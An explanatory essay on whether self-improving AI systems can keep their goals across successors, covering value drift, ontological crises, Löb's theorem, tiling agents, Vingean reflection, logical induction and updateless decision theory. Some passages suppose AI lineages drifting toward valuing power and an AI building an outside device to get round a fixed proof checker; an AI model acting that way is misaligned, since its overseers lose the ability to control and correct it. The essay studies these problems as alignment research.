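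He applies the point to an AI that was rewarded in training for making paperclips but came to value bending metal into paperclip shapes. If this AI trains a successor with the same objective function, the successor may discover that casting is more efficient and come to value that instead. The successor would make more paperclips and so do better on the objective function, but the original AI would consider it a failure because it doesn't value bending.

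Imitation should be safer than training by reward, because the original can answer as many questions as the training needs, including questions about floods. But somebody has to think of the questions. A model too small to copy everything will also lose something, and mistakes that happen only in a flood will barely change a score averaged over ordinary days. The original's best defence is to test the small model in situations where the goals it is likely to have learned would lead to different choices. The original is more capable than its successor and can judge the answers. It has to repeat the testing after each retraining, but it can reuse its methods, and some of its questions if the new model hasn't trained on them.

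### A design with no separate place for the goal

It is harder to judge a successor that is more capable than its maker and works on a new principle. If the library AI's goal were stored in a separate module, the AI might keep that module and replace everything else. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, thinks it may be possible to build competitive AIs this way, with the parts that hold their values "small, modular, redundantly stored" and insulated from changes elsewhere. He thinks the values of such AIs might drift much less than human values do, but still expects competition and shifts in influence to change them.

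Tomasik concedes that goal preservation might be feasible for a single agent with a clearly specified utility function. But he finds it plausible that future AI will instead be a "society" of parts with no such function, like an ecosystem, an economy or even a brain. Hanson's *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk* supports part of this view. He observes that more competent systems tend to be larger and more complex, which makes it harder to isolate small parts that encode their values. He adds that such systems tend to lose a larger percentage of their resources to problems like preserving values over time.

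Hanson and Tomasik disagree less than they seem to, because Hanson was describing what might be possible and Tomasik was guessing what is likely to exist. How much an agent gives up by keeping its goal in a separate module depends on whether modular designs can perform as well as others. If the best designs have no separable goal, an agent that insists on a module has to reject them, perhaps in every generation. Even keeping a module labelled "utility function" doesn't guarantee that the goal is preserved, because what the formula leads a system to do depends on how the rest of the system interprets it.

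The library AI may have no such module. Salib points out that current training methods scatter an AI's learned goals across billions of parameters, in a form nobody can fully read. Such an AI would have to interpret itself before it could write its goal down for another design, and it might leave things out. *Value drift threat models* compares this to moral philosophy, in which people who need to justify every thought can end up describing a world without fun, although they care about fun. An AI may likewise draw on only a few of its many motives when it designs a successor. Other values may depend on a particular way of thinking, so an upgrade that replaces that way of thinking would destroy them too.

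An agent might reasonably accept such a loss if it happened only once. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, a group of humans could prefer an AI that mostly shares their values, and never needs another imperfect handover, to a long series of human generations that each pass on their values imperfectly. If the first handover keeps 90% of what they value and later ones lose nothing, then after 11 generations more of it survives than if every handover had kept 99%.

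### A successor with different concepts

A goal that the library AI can read and copy perfectly may still fail if the words in it change meaning. Most goals refer to concepts an agent has learned, and when those concepts change, it is unclear what happens to the goal. Researchers call this an ontological crisis, because an agent's ontology is its picture of what kinds of things exist.

The library AI's goal is to keep books available to readers. Its successor might no longer treat a book as an object or a file, and instead work with patterns of language from which it can regenerate any book word for word on request. The old AI never had to decide whether a book is available if it is on no shelf and in no file, but can be produced in a second. Two successors could therefore keep the wording of the goal unchanged, and one could pulp the whole collection while the other preserved it.

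Someone has to decide what counts as passing the test before more floods can show which of them is faithful. The old AI may be unable to decide this without learning the new concepts, and learning them might change its own goals. It could require the successor to keep thinking in terms of shelves and files, but that might lose much of the benefit of the new design.

*Value drift threat models* describes how values could drift across a line of AIs. The first AI has many values, including care for humans. Each successor understands that care differently, and once the AIs are powerful enough, nothing outside them reliably restores the original concept. An interest in power, tools or greater intelligence survives because the environment keeps rewarding it. An AI in the line might notice the change and stop it, or it might consider the change moral progress, as people now do with the rejection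 of slavery.

The essay doesn't estimate how likely this is. The earlier AIs might even be ones that would have approved some of the changes, in which case those changes wouldn't be drift. But the example gives a reason why some goals are harder to keep than others. An agent may never discover that it has misunderstood care for humans, whereas misunderstanding power would soon leave it with less power.

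### Whether the hard part has to be done again

The optimistic and pessimistic views on whether an AI must keep spending resources to preserve its goals come from an exchange between the person who set out the five-step argument and a commenter. The commenter, the optimist, imagined agents a thousand years after AI had overtaken humans. These agents could be fairly sure of a successor's goals using about a joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre. A successor that attacked its maker would cause vastly greater losses, so no agent would skimp on the check.

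The commenter conceded that the first steps could take a lot of work, because a neural network with no readable goal would have to work out for itself most of the theory of passing on goals. Later designs might need some new mathematics, though probably not many kinds. The commenter also expected few handovers before AIs learned to pass on their goals reliably. An AI that can build a successor is already at least as good at AI design as the best humans, and it would have little reason to build one that wasn't much smarter than itself.

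The essay's author replied with the example of a neural network that has acquired the goal of making paperclips and aims to build a better version of itself on specialised hardware. It may understand no more about how its parameters produce that goal than a human researcher would. Tools for interpreting networks will improve, but AI designs will also change, so each more capable design could raise the problem again. The author granted that checking might eventually take little effort if every agent settled on one thoroughly tested architecture, but competition could shape goals for a long time before that happened.

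The claim that the cost comes only once rests on three assumptions. The first is that the theory covers designs nobody has invented yet, or that there are few kinds of design to cover. The second is that the agent can survive competition while it works through the first, difficult restatement. The third is that its successors will keep their goals in a form that is easy to check, even if another kind of design would be faster. The third is the least secure. If the fastest designs have no readable goal, an agent that refuses to use those designs loses ground even if its checks are perfect and use no resources.

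The opposing view also requires the work of checking successors to grow about as fast as the agents' resources, or the checks to involve waiting that no amount of computing power can shorten. It isn't enough for successors to keep getting harder to check. Suppose a careful lineage initially loses 10% of its growth to checking, and a rival starts with equal resources but doesn't check. If the work of checking doubles each generation while resources triple, the share of growth lost shrinks by a third each time, and the careful lineage keeps about 42% of the total. If both double, the share stays at 10%, and after 100 generations the careful lineage has almost none of the total.

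*AGI and Lock-in* supports the optimists less than its conclusions suggest. It argues that people could build AIs that keep an institution's goals, given enough time and investment, but it assumes an institution dominant enough to stop everyone else from using unfaithful AIs. Such an institution can use slow and inefficient checks, and it needs nothing more capable than human-level AI. An agent racing against rivals that are indifferent to preserving their goals needs a quick check that works on minds more capable than its own. Mathematical proof is an obvious candidate, because a valid proof about a program holds however capable the program is.

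## Checking a successor by proof: the Löbian obstacle

A computer can usually check a proof much faster than anyone can find one, so a weak AI could in principle approve a far more capable successor by checking the right proof. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked what would happen if an AI used this method for every decision, including the decision to build a successor. Their Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, shows that the most straightforward version of such an AI can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

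An agent tiles if it approves successors that share its decision rule and goals, and those successors approve others of the same kind, like identical tiles covering a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* examines whether an agent can trust its successors in the sense of being able to prove that whatever they conclude will be true.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose the library AI reasons in a theory *T*, a fixed set of axioms and rules for drawing conclusions. *T* might be Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, or ZFC, the axioms of set theory that underlie most of mathematics. Let *G* be the statement that the collection stays readable and available. The AI takes an action only if it finds a proof in *T* that the action leads to *G*. Otherwise it does nothing, which is assumed to be harmless.

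Building a successor is an action too, so the AI needs a proof that building it leads to *G*. It can read the successor's program, and it sees that the successor also acts only on proofs in *T*. The obvious argument has three lines:

1. If the successor takes an action, then *T* proves that the action leads to *G*.
2. If *T* proves that an action leads to *G*, then the action does lead to *G*.
3. So every action the successor takes leads to *G*.

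Line 2 is a claim about *T* itself. Most people would readily accept it, but the AI has to prove every line in *T*, including this one.

Line 2 matters only for proofs that nobody has found yet. If the old AI has a particular proof, it can follow the steps and reach the conclusion itself. But the successor will go on finding proofs for years, perhaps after the old AI has shut down. To check them all in advance, the old AI would have to do all the successor's thinking, which would make the successor unnecessary.

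### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for "*T* proves φ", and *T* ⊢ φ when *T* really does prove φ. Line 2 then has the form □φ → φ. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that for any theory strong enough to do basic arithmetic,

if *T* ⊢ (□φ → φ), then *T* ⊢ φ.

In words, *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ anyway.

The derivation uses a self-referring sentence *L*, which reads "If *T* proves *L*, then φ". Logicians have a standard way of building such sentences out of ordinary statements about numbers. The derivation also assumes that *T* proves □φ → φ.

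1. Suppose *T* proves *L*.
2. *T* can check that proof, so it also proves the statement "*T* proves *L*".
3. From *L* and "*T* proves *L*", *T* proves φ, because *L* is the sentence "If *T* proves *L*, then φ".
4. So if *T* proves *L*, it proves φ. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside *T*, which gives *T* ⊢ (□*L* → □φ).
5. Combining this with the assumption gives *T* ⊢ (□*L* → φ).
6. But □*L* → φ is just *L* again, so *T* has proved *L*.
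7. By steps 1 to 3, *T* proves φ.

The argument works for any φ. For example, φ could be "burning the collection leads to *G*". If *T* could prove line 2 for every action, it could also prove that burning the books keeps them readable, and the AI would be permitted to burn them. If φ is "0 = 1", the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

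The Löbian obstacle is that the AI has a short and convincing argument for accepting a successor as trustworthy as itself, but can't use it. This differs from the better-known fact that some true statements have no proof, which would only mean that the AI sometimes misses a good successor.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a more practical design with the same difficulty. Their agent has a fallback policy that gives a default action for every observation, such as doing nothing. A clever but not fully trusted component suggests a different action, with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, or the default action if it isn't.

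The programmers can easily argue that the agent does at least as well as the default if *T*'s theorems are true, because it takes either the default action or one that *T* proves is at least as good. The agent can't make the same argument for a successor with the same design, because *T* can't prove that everything it proves is true. If *T* included that principle about itself, it could also prove that every action is at least as good as the default, so the agent could justify any action.

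### Three generations with weaker theories

An agent can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let *T*₀ be ZFC. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus axioms stating that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, and let *T*₂ be *T*₁ plus the same axioms about *T*₁.

| Agent | Acts on proofs in | Why it can approve its successor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The library AI | *T*₂ | Its axioms include the truth of everything *T*₁ proves |
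| Its successor | *T*₁ | Its axioms include the truth of everything *T*₀ proves |
| The next successor | *T*₀ | It has no such axiom, so it can't approve an agent that also uses *T*₀ |

The library AI doesn't have to examine the third agent. Its successor will build that agent only after proving in *T*₁ that doing so leads to *G*, and the library AI accepts whatever *T*₁ proves. If the argument could continue forever, it would completely solve the tiling problem.

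The third agent could still move down to a much weaker theory, such as Peano arithmetic, because ZFC can prove that the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true. But every step down loses some reasoning power. The hydra game is an example. A player cuts heads off a branching monster that usually grows several more in response, and the hydra eventually dies however badly the player chooses. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. A theory that also assumes Peano arithmetic's theorems are true can prove it for all heights, because it can show that Peano arithmetic has a proof for each height and conclude that all of those proofs are right.

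The library AI may never need to know anything about hydras, but the more obvious problem is that the steps run out. In Fallenstein and Soares's example, an agent that starts with *T*₇ can rewrite itself seven times. Starting with a theory above all the numbered ones doesn't help, because the first successor has to use a numbered theory, which leaves only a finite number of steps. Logicians can extend the series much further, but every descent still ends after a finite number of steps.

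A finite supply can still be enormous, because *T* with the number one trillion takes only a few symbols to write. The assumption mathematicians usually make to show that ZFC is consistent is also enough to show that every theory in the series is consistent. In the model, even an agent that leaves its program unchanged is choosing a successor, so it may use up a step with every decision. At one decision per second, a trillion steps would last about 32,000 years. A finite supply might be enough for an agent that needed only a hundred generations to win a race. Fallenstein and Soares still found the method unsatisfactory, and it is strange for an agent to improve itself by building successors that can prove less and less.

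### Keeping the theory at full strength

Some easy repairs fail. For example, the AI might call an action acceptable if it is safe, or if *T* proves that it is acceptable. Then "if *T* proves that burning the books is acceptable, it is acceptable" is true by definition, so by Löb's theorem *T* proves that burning the books is acceptable.

Another approach uses an endless sequence of theories *T*₀, *T*₁, *T*₂, ..., each with an axiom that the next one's theorems are true, but this makes *T*₀ inconsistent. All the theories have the same form, so *T*₀ can prove that adding one to every index in any of its own proofs gives a proof in *T*₁. Because *T*₀ has an axiom that *T*₁'s theorems are true, it can then prove that its own proofs are sound, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

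Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repair this version by attaching a condition to each axiom. In *T*ₙ, the axiom that the next theory's proofs can be trusted applies only if the number *n* doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a slightly weaker form of ZFC. A theory based on Peano arithmetic can check any particular number by calculation, but it can't prove that all numbers meet the condition. It therefore can't prove that the conditions still hold when every index is increased by one. With this change, successors can continue forever without falling below a minimum strength.

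The drawback is that *T*₀ proves that ZF contains a contradiction, which hardly any mathematician believes. *T*₀ can prove that it would be inconsistent if every number passed, so it also proves that some number fails, and a failing number means a contradiction in ZF. An AI with this theory might look after books well, but few people would want its other decisions to depend on set theory.

The paper's other main solution is parametric polymorphism, a term from programming for code that works without knowing exactly what it will be applied to. Every generation uses the same theory, *T*ₖ, which contains a symbol *k* for some whole number. The theory doesn't specify which number it is. Its new axioms have the form

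if *k* > 0 and *T*ₖ proves φ(*k*), then φ(*k* − 1).

Suppose the successor acts only when it can prove that an action keeps the collection safe for *k* steps. The library AI can then conclude, if *k* is positive, that the successor's actions will keep the collection safe for *k* − 1 steps. If building the successor takes one step and does no damage, the collection stays safe for *k* steps in total, which is what the library AI needed to prove. The successor can use the same argument for the next generation.

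People outside the system can see that *k* may be as large as they like. If *k* is 0, the new axioms have no effect. If the theory holds when *k* is some number *n*, then everything it proves is true of *n*, so the new axioms also hold when *k* is *n* + 1. The collection is therefore safe for any finite number of steps. The agents can't draw this conclusion because they don't know what *k* is. It is hard to see what *k* would mean to an agent that used it to make real decisions. The paper presents the method as a technical success rather than a plausible way for an AI to think.

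Fallenstein and Soares report a more natural option, an infinite series of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory proves that the next is reliable, but only for claims that would fail at some definite time if they were false, such as "the AI never destroys the world". In a computable environment, a calculation could find the day that claim failed. The agent gives up general trust in its successor's proofs but can keep approving successors indefinitely.

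Comparisons between plans fit this restriction if the agent values later years less, by a fixed and computable formula. Suppose every plan scores between 0 and 1 each year, and each year counts half as much as the one before. The library AI's present plan scores 0.5 every year and a proposed plan scores 0.4. The test assumes that after the fourth year the proposal scores 1 every year and the present plan scores 0. Even then, the proposal totals 0.875 and the present plan about 0.94, so the first four years are enough to refute the claim that the proposal is at least as good. An agent that gives equal weight to every year of an endless future can't use this test.

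### The button that nobody presses

These restrictions look less arbitrary given what unlimited trust would allow. Suppose an agent's only goal is that a certain button gets pressed, no matter when. It can press the button now, or leave everything as it is and decide again at the next step.

If the agent fully trusts its own later reasoning, it can argue that at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it needn't press it now. It can reason the same way at every later step, and so never press the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. Every agent in this lineage keeps the original goal without drift, but none of them acts on it.

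In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that explains why the problem is hard to remove. It concerns endless series of theories in which each proves that everything the next one proves is true. Such theories can't be describing the ordinary whole numbers. They fit only nonstandard models, which are larger structures containing extra "numbers" that come after 0, 1, 2 and all the rest. The theory may therefore prove that someone presses the button at some step, although no ordinary number counts the steps until then. The condition about ZF has a similar effect, because the number that supposedly encodes a contradiction isn't an ordinary number either.

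An agent that reasons in plain ZFC can't prove that its later self will press the button, so it takes the default action and presses it now. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox. Their own restricted trust is safe for a similar reason. The agent can't accept "someone will eventually press the button" on its successor's word, because even if that claim is false, there is no particular day on which it fails.

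A commenter under *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* doubted that any of this was a real problem, because the argument for waiting fails only if the chain of successors has no end. In a finite universe, or if the first agent builds in a countdown, some agent will eventually be unable to pass the job on. That seems right, and it suggests that giving the task a deadline would be an easy precaution. The weakening theories already contain a countdown, because an agent with *T*₇ can put the job off only until *T*₀. The Eudaimonians' plan to postpone happy lives also relies on there being a last galaxy.

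But this helps only if the agent knows that the chain ends, or if it cares about delay. Fallenstein and Soares also mention a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs and has almost the same fault, so the paradox isn't just an oddity of formal proofs.

### What the obstacle costs

Because of the Löbian obstacle, the library AI loses the benefits of designs it rejects because it can't verify them. In the strictest version, the AI could lose all the growth it would get from redesigning itself. Having a million times as many computers wouldn't help it prove line 2.

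Few agents would have reason to be that strict. An agent can approve some changes without relying on future proofs. Suppose the library AI wants to replace a slow program for sorting its catalogue with a fast one. If it can prove that both always produce the same list, it knows the change won't affect which books it recommends, whatever it thinks of *T*. Critics of the research point out that people already use software to verify complicated programs, partly by choosing programs that are easy to reason about. An AI designing its own successor can do the same.

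The usual reply is to consider the millionth successor, which the 999,999th designed using ideas the first agent couldn't understand. The first agent can't inspect that successor's program line by line. It can only argue that each agent was careful in approving the next, which requires some general trust in later reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, treat reliable reasoning about much more intelligent future versions as a problem in its own right. So the sorting program is a good answer to the claim that a proof-based agent can't change at all, but it does little to solve the problem of a long line of increasingly capable successors.

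The agent could also test its successors in simulation instead of insisting on proof, as the library AI does with its floods. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the paper, defends proofs by arguing that tests leave a separate chance of disaster at every self-modification. He meant this only for changes to the parts of an AI that represent or interpret its goals, and only at some stages of its development.

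Yudkowsky conceded that the model was very far from how a realistic AI would work, and compared it to a theory of perfect chess. Knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power doesn't get anyone close to building a strong chess computer, but someone who couldn't explain even that much would be too confused about chess to build one. A critic in the discussion replied that there were perhaps ten billion about equally likely models of a self-improving AI, so work on any single one would probably be irrelevant. The critic said one might as well study the Chinese economy, which also improves itself. Yudkowsky answered that research has to start with some definite model, because otherwise nobody can say exactly what the model is missing.

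The model is of little use for estimating how much work it takes to check today's systems. A trained neural network doesn't act on proofs, and nobody can write down the statement *G* that a proof about its successor would have to establish. Even if such a network completely trusted its successor's logic, it would still have to work out what its own goal is, and Löb's theorem has no bearing on how long that would take.

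The partial solutions do support the optimists on one narrow point. In parametric polymorphism, the argument is hard to find, but each generation can then reuse it without a harder proof. So for an agent with a clear goal and a readable program, nothing in the logic makes the goal harder to preserve with each generation. However, the paper gets this result in a very simple world. It extends the method to deterministic but partly unknown environments, and has only what its abstract calls "a very crude extension" to probability. It leaves open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

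### A checker that no successor may change

Someone might object that this problem comes from letting the AI rewrite the part of itself that checks proofs. Suppose its makers keep a small checking program permanently fixed. The AI can change anything else about itself, but the checker must approve every action.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper describes a rule of this kind. The AI must prove that an action in the outside world leads to *G*, but for a change inside itself, it need only prove that the same rule will govern everything it does afterwards. The second proof is about how a program works and doesn't require *T*'s theorems to be true. The library AI could therefore redesign itself as often as it liked without being blocked by Löb's theorem. Its makers, who do believe that *T*'s theorems are true, could be confident that it would keep serving *G*.

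This works as long as inside and outside stay distinct. But the library AI might want to add a processor, which starts outside the system and ends up inside it. It might also build a separate machine to run a branch library. If that counts as an outside action, the AI has to prove that everything the machine does will lead to *G*, so the obstacle returns. If the rule forbids some change inside the AI, it might build an outside device to make the change. Fallenstein and Soares add that a self-improving AI may eventually want to spread across many computers, with no single part that is clearly the agent.

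The makers could extend the line to cover any machine that carries a working copy of the checker. That would probably work for forty branch libraries. It would be harder to maintain across a large population of AIs that build their own hardware, but a competent AI might manage it.

A fixed checker also fixes the terms in which the goal is stated. One commenter under Yudkowsky's announcement proposed an AI that could change its beliefs but never its thinking or decision algorithms, and noted that the meaning of its main goal would still depend on those beliefs. If the successor represents books as patterns it can regenerate on request, a checker that can represent only objects and files may approve pulping the physical books or reject every useful improvement. Somebody would have to update the checker to handle the new concepts, so it could not stay fixed.

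The objection seems good to me for an AI that stays on its makers' computers and has a goal they can state. Such an AI doesn't need to prove that its checker is trustworthy if its makers have already decided that it is. But the arrangement gives up improvements to the checker, which could be a serious disadvantage in a competitive world. Suppose a later version of the library AI makes a decision in a millisecond and the checker takes a second to approve it. Unless faster hardware or many copies of the checker can close the gap, the AI acts a thousand times more slowly than it makes decisions.

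## Trusting a more capable successor without a full proof

The library AI could avoid that delay by checking its successor's design once, before the handover, and then leaving every decision to the successor. It would then have to approve choices it can't foresee. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, explains that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor and wouldn't need it.

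The library AI can still reason about the successor's goals and how it makes choices. Fallenstein and Soares call this Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict an agent smarter than they are.

### Approving moves that nobody has foreseen

LessWrong's *Vingean reflection*, an entry edited by Yudkowsky, uses the chess computer Deep Blue as its example. When Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, its programmers did not know in advance what moves either player would make. They still had good reason to believe it was trying to win, because they understood how it searched through possible continuations of the game. If a misplaced minus sign had made such a program prefer bad positions to good ones, it would have played to lose with the same skill. A programmer could have found the mistake by reading the code, without predicting any moves.

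Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that the maker has to approve a design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do. A reader there objected that someone could technically work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That would produce the right moves, but only by running the program slowly. Someone who examined one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second's work by a machine that examines 200 million positions a second. They would also need to know Kasparov's moves in advance.

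Chess is an easy case because the rules define winning. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* contrasts a military drone, which programmers might verify against fixed rules of engagement, with an artificial general that runs a whole war and invents strategies nobody expected. The library AI's successor is more like the general. The library AI can't list the situations its successor will meet, and "readable and available" is harder to define than checkmate.

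An agent faces the same problem when it decides whether to think for another minute. It can't know in advance what it will conclude, but it has to expect the extra thinking to serve its present goals.

The proof-based agents of the previous section respect the limit, since they reason about "every action the successor takes" without listing the actions. Standard expected-utility theory doesn't account for it, because the theory assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Under that assumption, an agent that has read its successor's program knows every choice it will make. A realistic agent can know the program and still be unsure of its output. Researchers call this logical uncertainty.

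### Why probabilities avoid the strict form of the obstacle

An agent that reasons with probabilities doesn't have to prove that its successor's conclusions are true, and may only need to consider them very likely. Löb's theorem stops a proof-based agent from trusting its own kind of proof in general. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

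Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilities, as a short example shows. An agent can prove that 0 = 1 is false. It also knows that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1, so it can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 90%. This makes the "if" part of the sentence "if I give 0 = 1 a probability of at least 90%, then 0 = 1" false. In logic, a false "if" part makes the whole sentence true, so the agent can prove the sentence. If Löb's theorem carried over, the agent could then prove 0 = 1, which a consistent agent can't do.

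Löb's derivation needs a theory that has proved something to also prove that it has done so. The derivation fails for an agent that reasons with probabilities, because the matching step requires the agent to know its own probabilities, and no agent can know all of them exactly. An example is the sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 30%", which is false if the agent gives it 30% and true if the agent gives it 29%. An agent that knew its own figure exactly would know whether the sentence was true, and should have given it 0% or 100% instead.

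Paul Christiano and three co-authors avoided the contradiction by letting the agent know its own probabilities only to within a margin. The margin can be arbitrarily small, but Löb's argument works only if it is zero. The total error can stay small even over a long lineage. If the first handover allows an error of 0.1% and the limit halves at each later one, the total stays below 0.2%.

This removes a proof that trust is impossible, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to trust. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, an announcement of Christiano's work, warned that the obstacle would remain until someone had a computable version and had worked through how a self-modifying agent would use it. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* adds that many of the old difficulties reappear in early probabilistic logics, including the agent that forever puts off pressing its button.

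### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction is a computable method of assigning probabilities under logical uncertainty. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it as a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. A reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits from it.

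Suppose the library AI can simulate one flood a day, and it prices the statement "the successor saves the manuscripts in flood *n*" at 60 cents for every *n*. If each simulation shows that the statement is true, a trader who buys one share a day gains 40 cents each time, and the total profit grows without limit. A logical inductor can't keep a price that allows this, so it has to learn the pattern and raise its prices for floods it hasn't simulated yet. This is a form of Vingean reflection, because the reasoner becomes confident about what a program will do before running it.

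*Logical Induction* (2016), the longer paper, also shows that logical inductors learn to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones. Intuitively, their beliefs work like market prices. If traders could foresee that a 60-cent share would sell for 90 cents after another year of thought, they would buy it now and sell it then. To avoid being exploited this way repeatedly, a reasoner must set its present price to reflect what it expects to believe later.

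The library AI needs more than this result to justify a handover. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and it may make finitely many serious mistakes while it learns. A trader profiting from a few mistakes does little harm to the theory, but one mistaken handover might end the lineage. The result also covers only the accuracy of beliefs, not goals. An AI that burns books could accurately predict which books will burn, so the library AI could trust all of its predictions and still have good reason not to install it.

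### When an agent leaves its later self alone

Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if it would rather not modify the other when given the opportunity. The two can be the same agent at different times, and an agent tiles if it always trusts its later selves.

Shared goals don't guarantee this kind of trust. Suppose Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks for $10. On tails, Omega pays $100, but only to someone who would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that will pay up expects to gain $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory, the two most popular, would refuse. Before the toss, such an agent would therefore want to alter its later self, even though its later self wants money just as much.

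Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) removes this motive. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation, so it pays the $10. It judges actions by its prior, the probabilities it had before making any observations. Demski and colleagues sketch tiling results for two versions of UDT.

The later version, UDT 1.1, compares whole policies, each of which lists a response to every possible situation. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is another that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing. For example, a robot could pretend to solder its own circuits and then behave as if it had. If results depend only on outward behaviour, an assumption Demski and colleagues call Policy Fairness, the two policies are equally good, so self-modification is never strictly better. The argument needs some such assumption, because an environment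 could give worse results to agents that don't modify themselves.

Policy Fairness excludes several reasons the library AI might have to change itself. For example, other libraries might lend manuscripts only to an AI whose stored goals they have inspected, so results would depend on more than its behaviour. Under Policy Fairness, a faster program that makes the same choices is also no improvement, although speed is one of the main reasons to build a successor.

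The UDT 1.1 result isn't Vingean either, because a single calculation chooses the whole policy and no decision has to rely on another. The calculation is also infeasible. With two possible actions in each of 300 situations, there are 2³⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The original version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. On observing *o*, it takes the action *a* with the highest

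E[*u* | the agent's response to *o* is *a*],

where *u* is its utility and the expectation uses its prior. This is closer to how a real agent could work, but its separate choices may not fit together. Suppose the agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, red looks better, and it may end up with $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would have reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

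One of the theorems for UDT 1.0 assumes such coordination problems away, and Demski and colleagues are unhappy with it because the agent then trusts itself only by assuming that its decisions are good. Their main theorem makes the agent reason about its own decision rule. Suppose the library AI considers fixing its response to the next flood now. The argument that it has no reason to do so runs as follows:

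1. Fixing the response is worth exactly as much as pretending to fix it, given that the AI would respond that way anyway. This is a fairness assumption for single actions.
2. That is worth no more than the best pair consisting of something the AI could do now without modifying itself and a response to the flood.
3. The AI expects to do at least as well with whichever flood response its own calculation of the best pair selects, even if it doesn't know which response that is. Demski and colleagues call this Faith in Joint Argmax.
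4. The AI is certain that the flood response that looks best by itself is also the one in the best pair. This assumption rules out problems like the two buttons.
5. The AI is certain that it will follow its decision rule when the flood comes, so it can expect all this without changing anything.

The theorem also requires every self-modification to fix exactly one response to one situation and never to force a further modification. Demski and colleagues call these limits severe and expect that future work can relax them, but not completely. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

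They also criticise the third step, which requires the agent to know how good its future choice will be without knowing what the choice is, like a chess player who knows the exact value of the next move before finding it. They describe this as almost a violation of the Vingean principle. A more capable successor would also be hardest to judge at this step, since the library AI may have no idea how much better than itself the successor will do.

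The theorem shows that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself. If the agent is indifferent, the theorem doesn't rule out the change. It also assumes that all the agent's moments share one utility function from the start and that any modification works as intended. So it addresses whether an agent would want a different successor, but not whether an agent trying to build a faithful one might make a mistake. Much of the drift would probably happen through such mistakes.

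Demski and colleagues present all their results as mathematical sketches, and the last part of their paper is conjecture. They would like to build UDT on logical induction, but an agent that acts on commitments made before it had thought about anything would be relying on nearly arbitrary beliefs. It would have to treat the results of its own thinking as something like observations, and a full record of its future beliefs is too large for its present beliefs to cover. Sam Eisenstat proposed a modification that deals with the size problem. Earlier work with Martín Soto produced a version of UDT, which Demski and colleagues say wasn't very good, but no tiling theorem. LessWrong lists two 2018 attempts at probabilistic tiling, one titled *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard*, and a May 2025 post by James Payor on what he calls a small tiling result.

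### Proofs and benchmark scores

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical system that can rewrite any part of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. It makes a change only after proving that the change is useful according to a formal utility function, which accounts for computing time and expected future success. The proof must show that making the change now is better than continuing to search for another. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can't get stuck on a design that is better only than similar designs.

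Some useful changes can't be proved useful. Schmidhuber replies that people couldn't do much about those either. That seems wrong in a competitive world, because people adopt unproved improvements all the time after trying them out, and a rival that does the same will benefit from them.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) works roughly like such a rival. It is a coding agent that edits its own program and keeps changes that do well on coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks. The University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a related system that stores working versions in an archive and uses a frozen evaluator to score those selected for testing. The system rates a version by how well all its descendants do, an idea taken from the Huxley-Gödel Machine. An edit that makes later improvements easier can therefore count in a version's favour even if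 that version's own score doesn't rise.

With testing, the agent doesn't have to describe itself and its surroundings in axioms, state its goal formally or search for a proof. Testing works on a neural network that nobody can read, and it lets the agent accept an improvement that nobody can explain. These are large advantages for the library AI, and the ability to accept unexplained improvements might matter most in a race.

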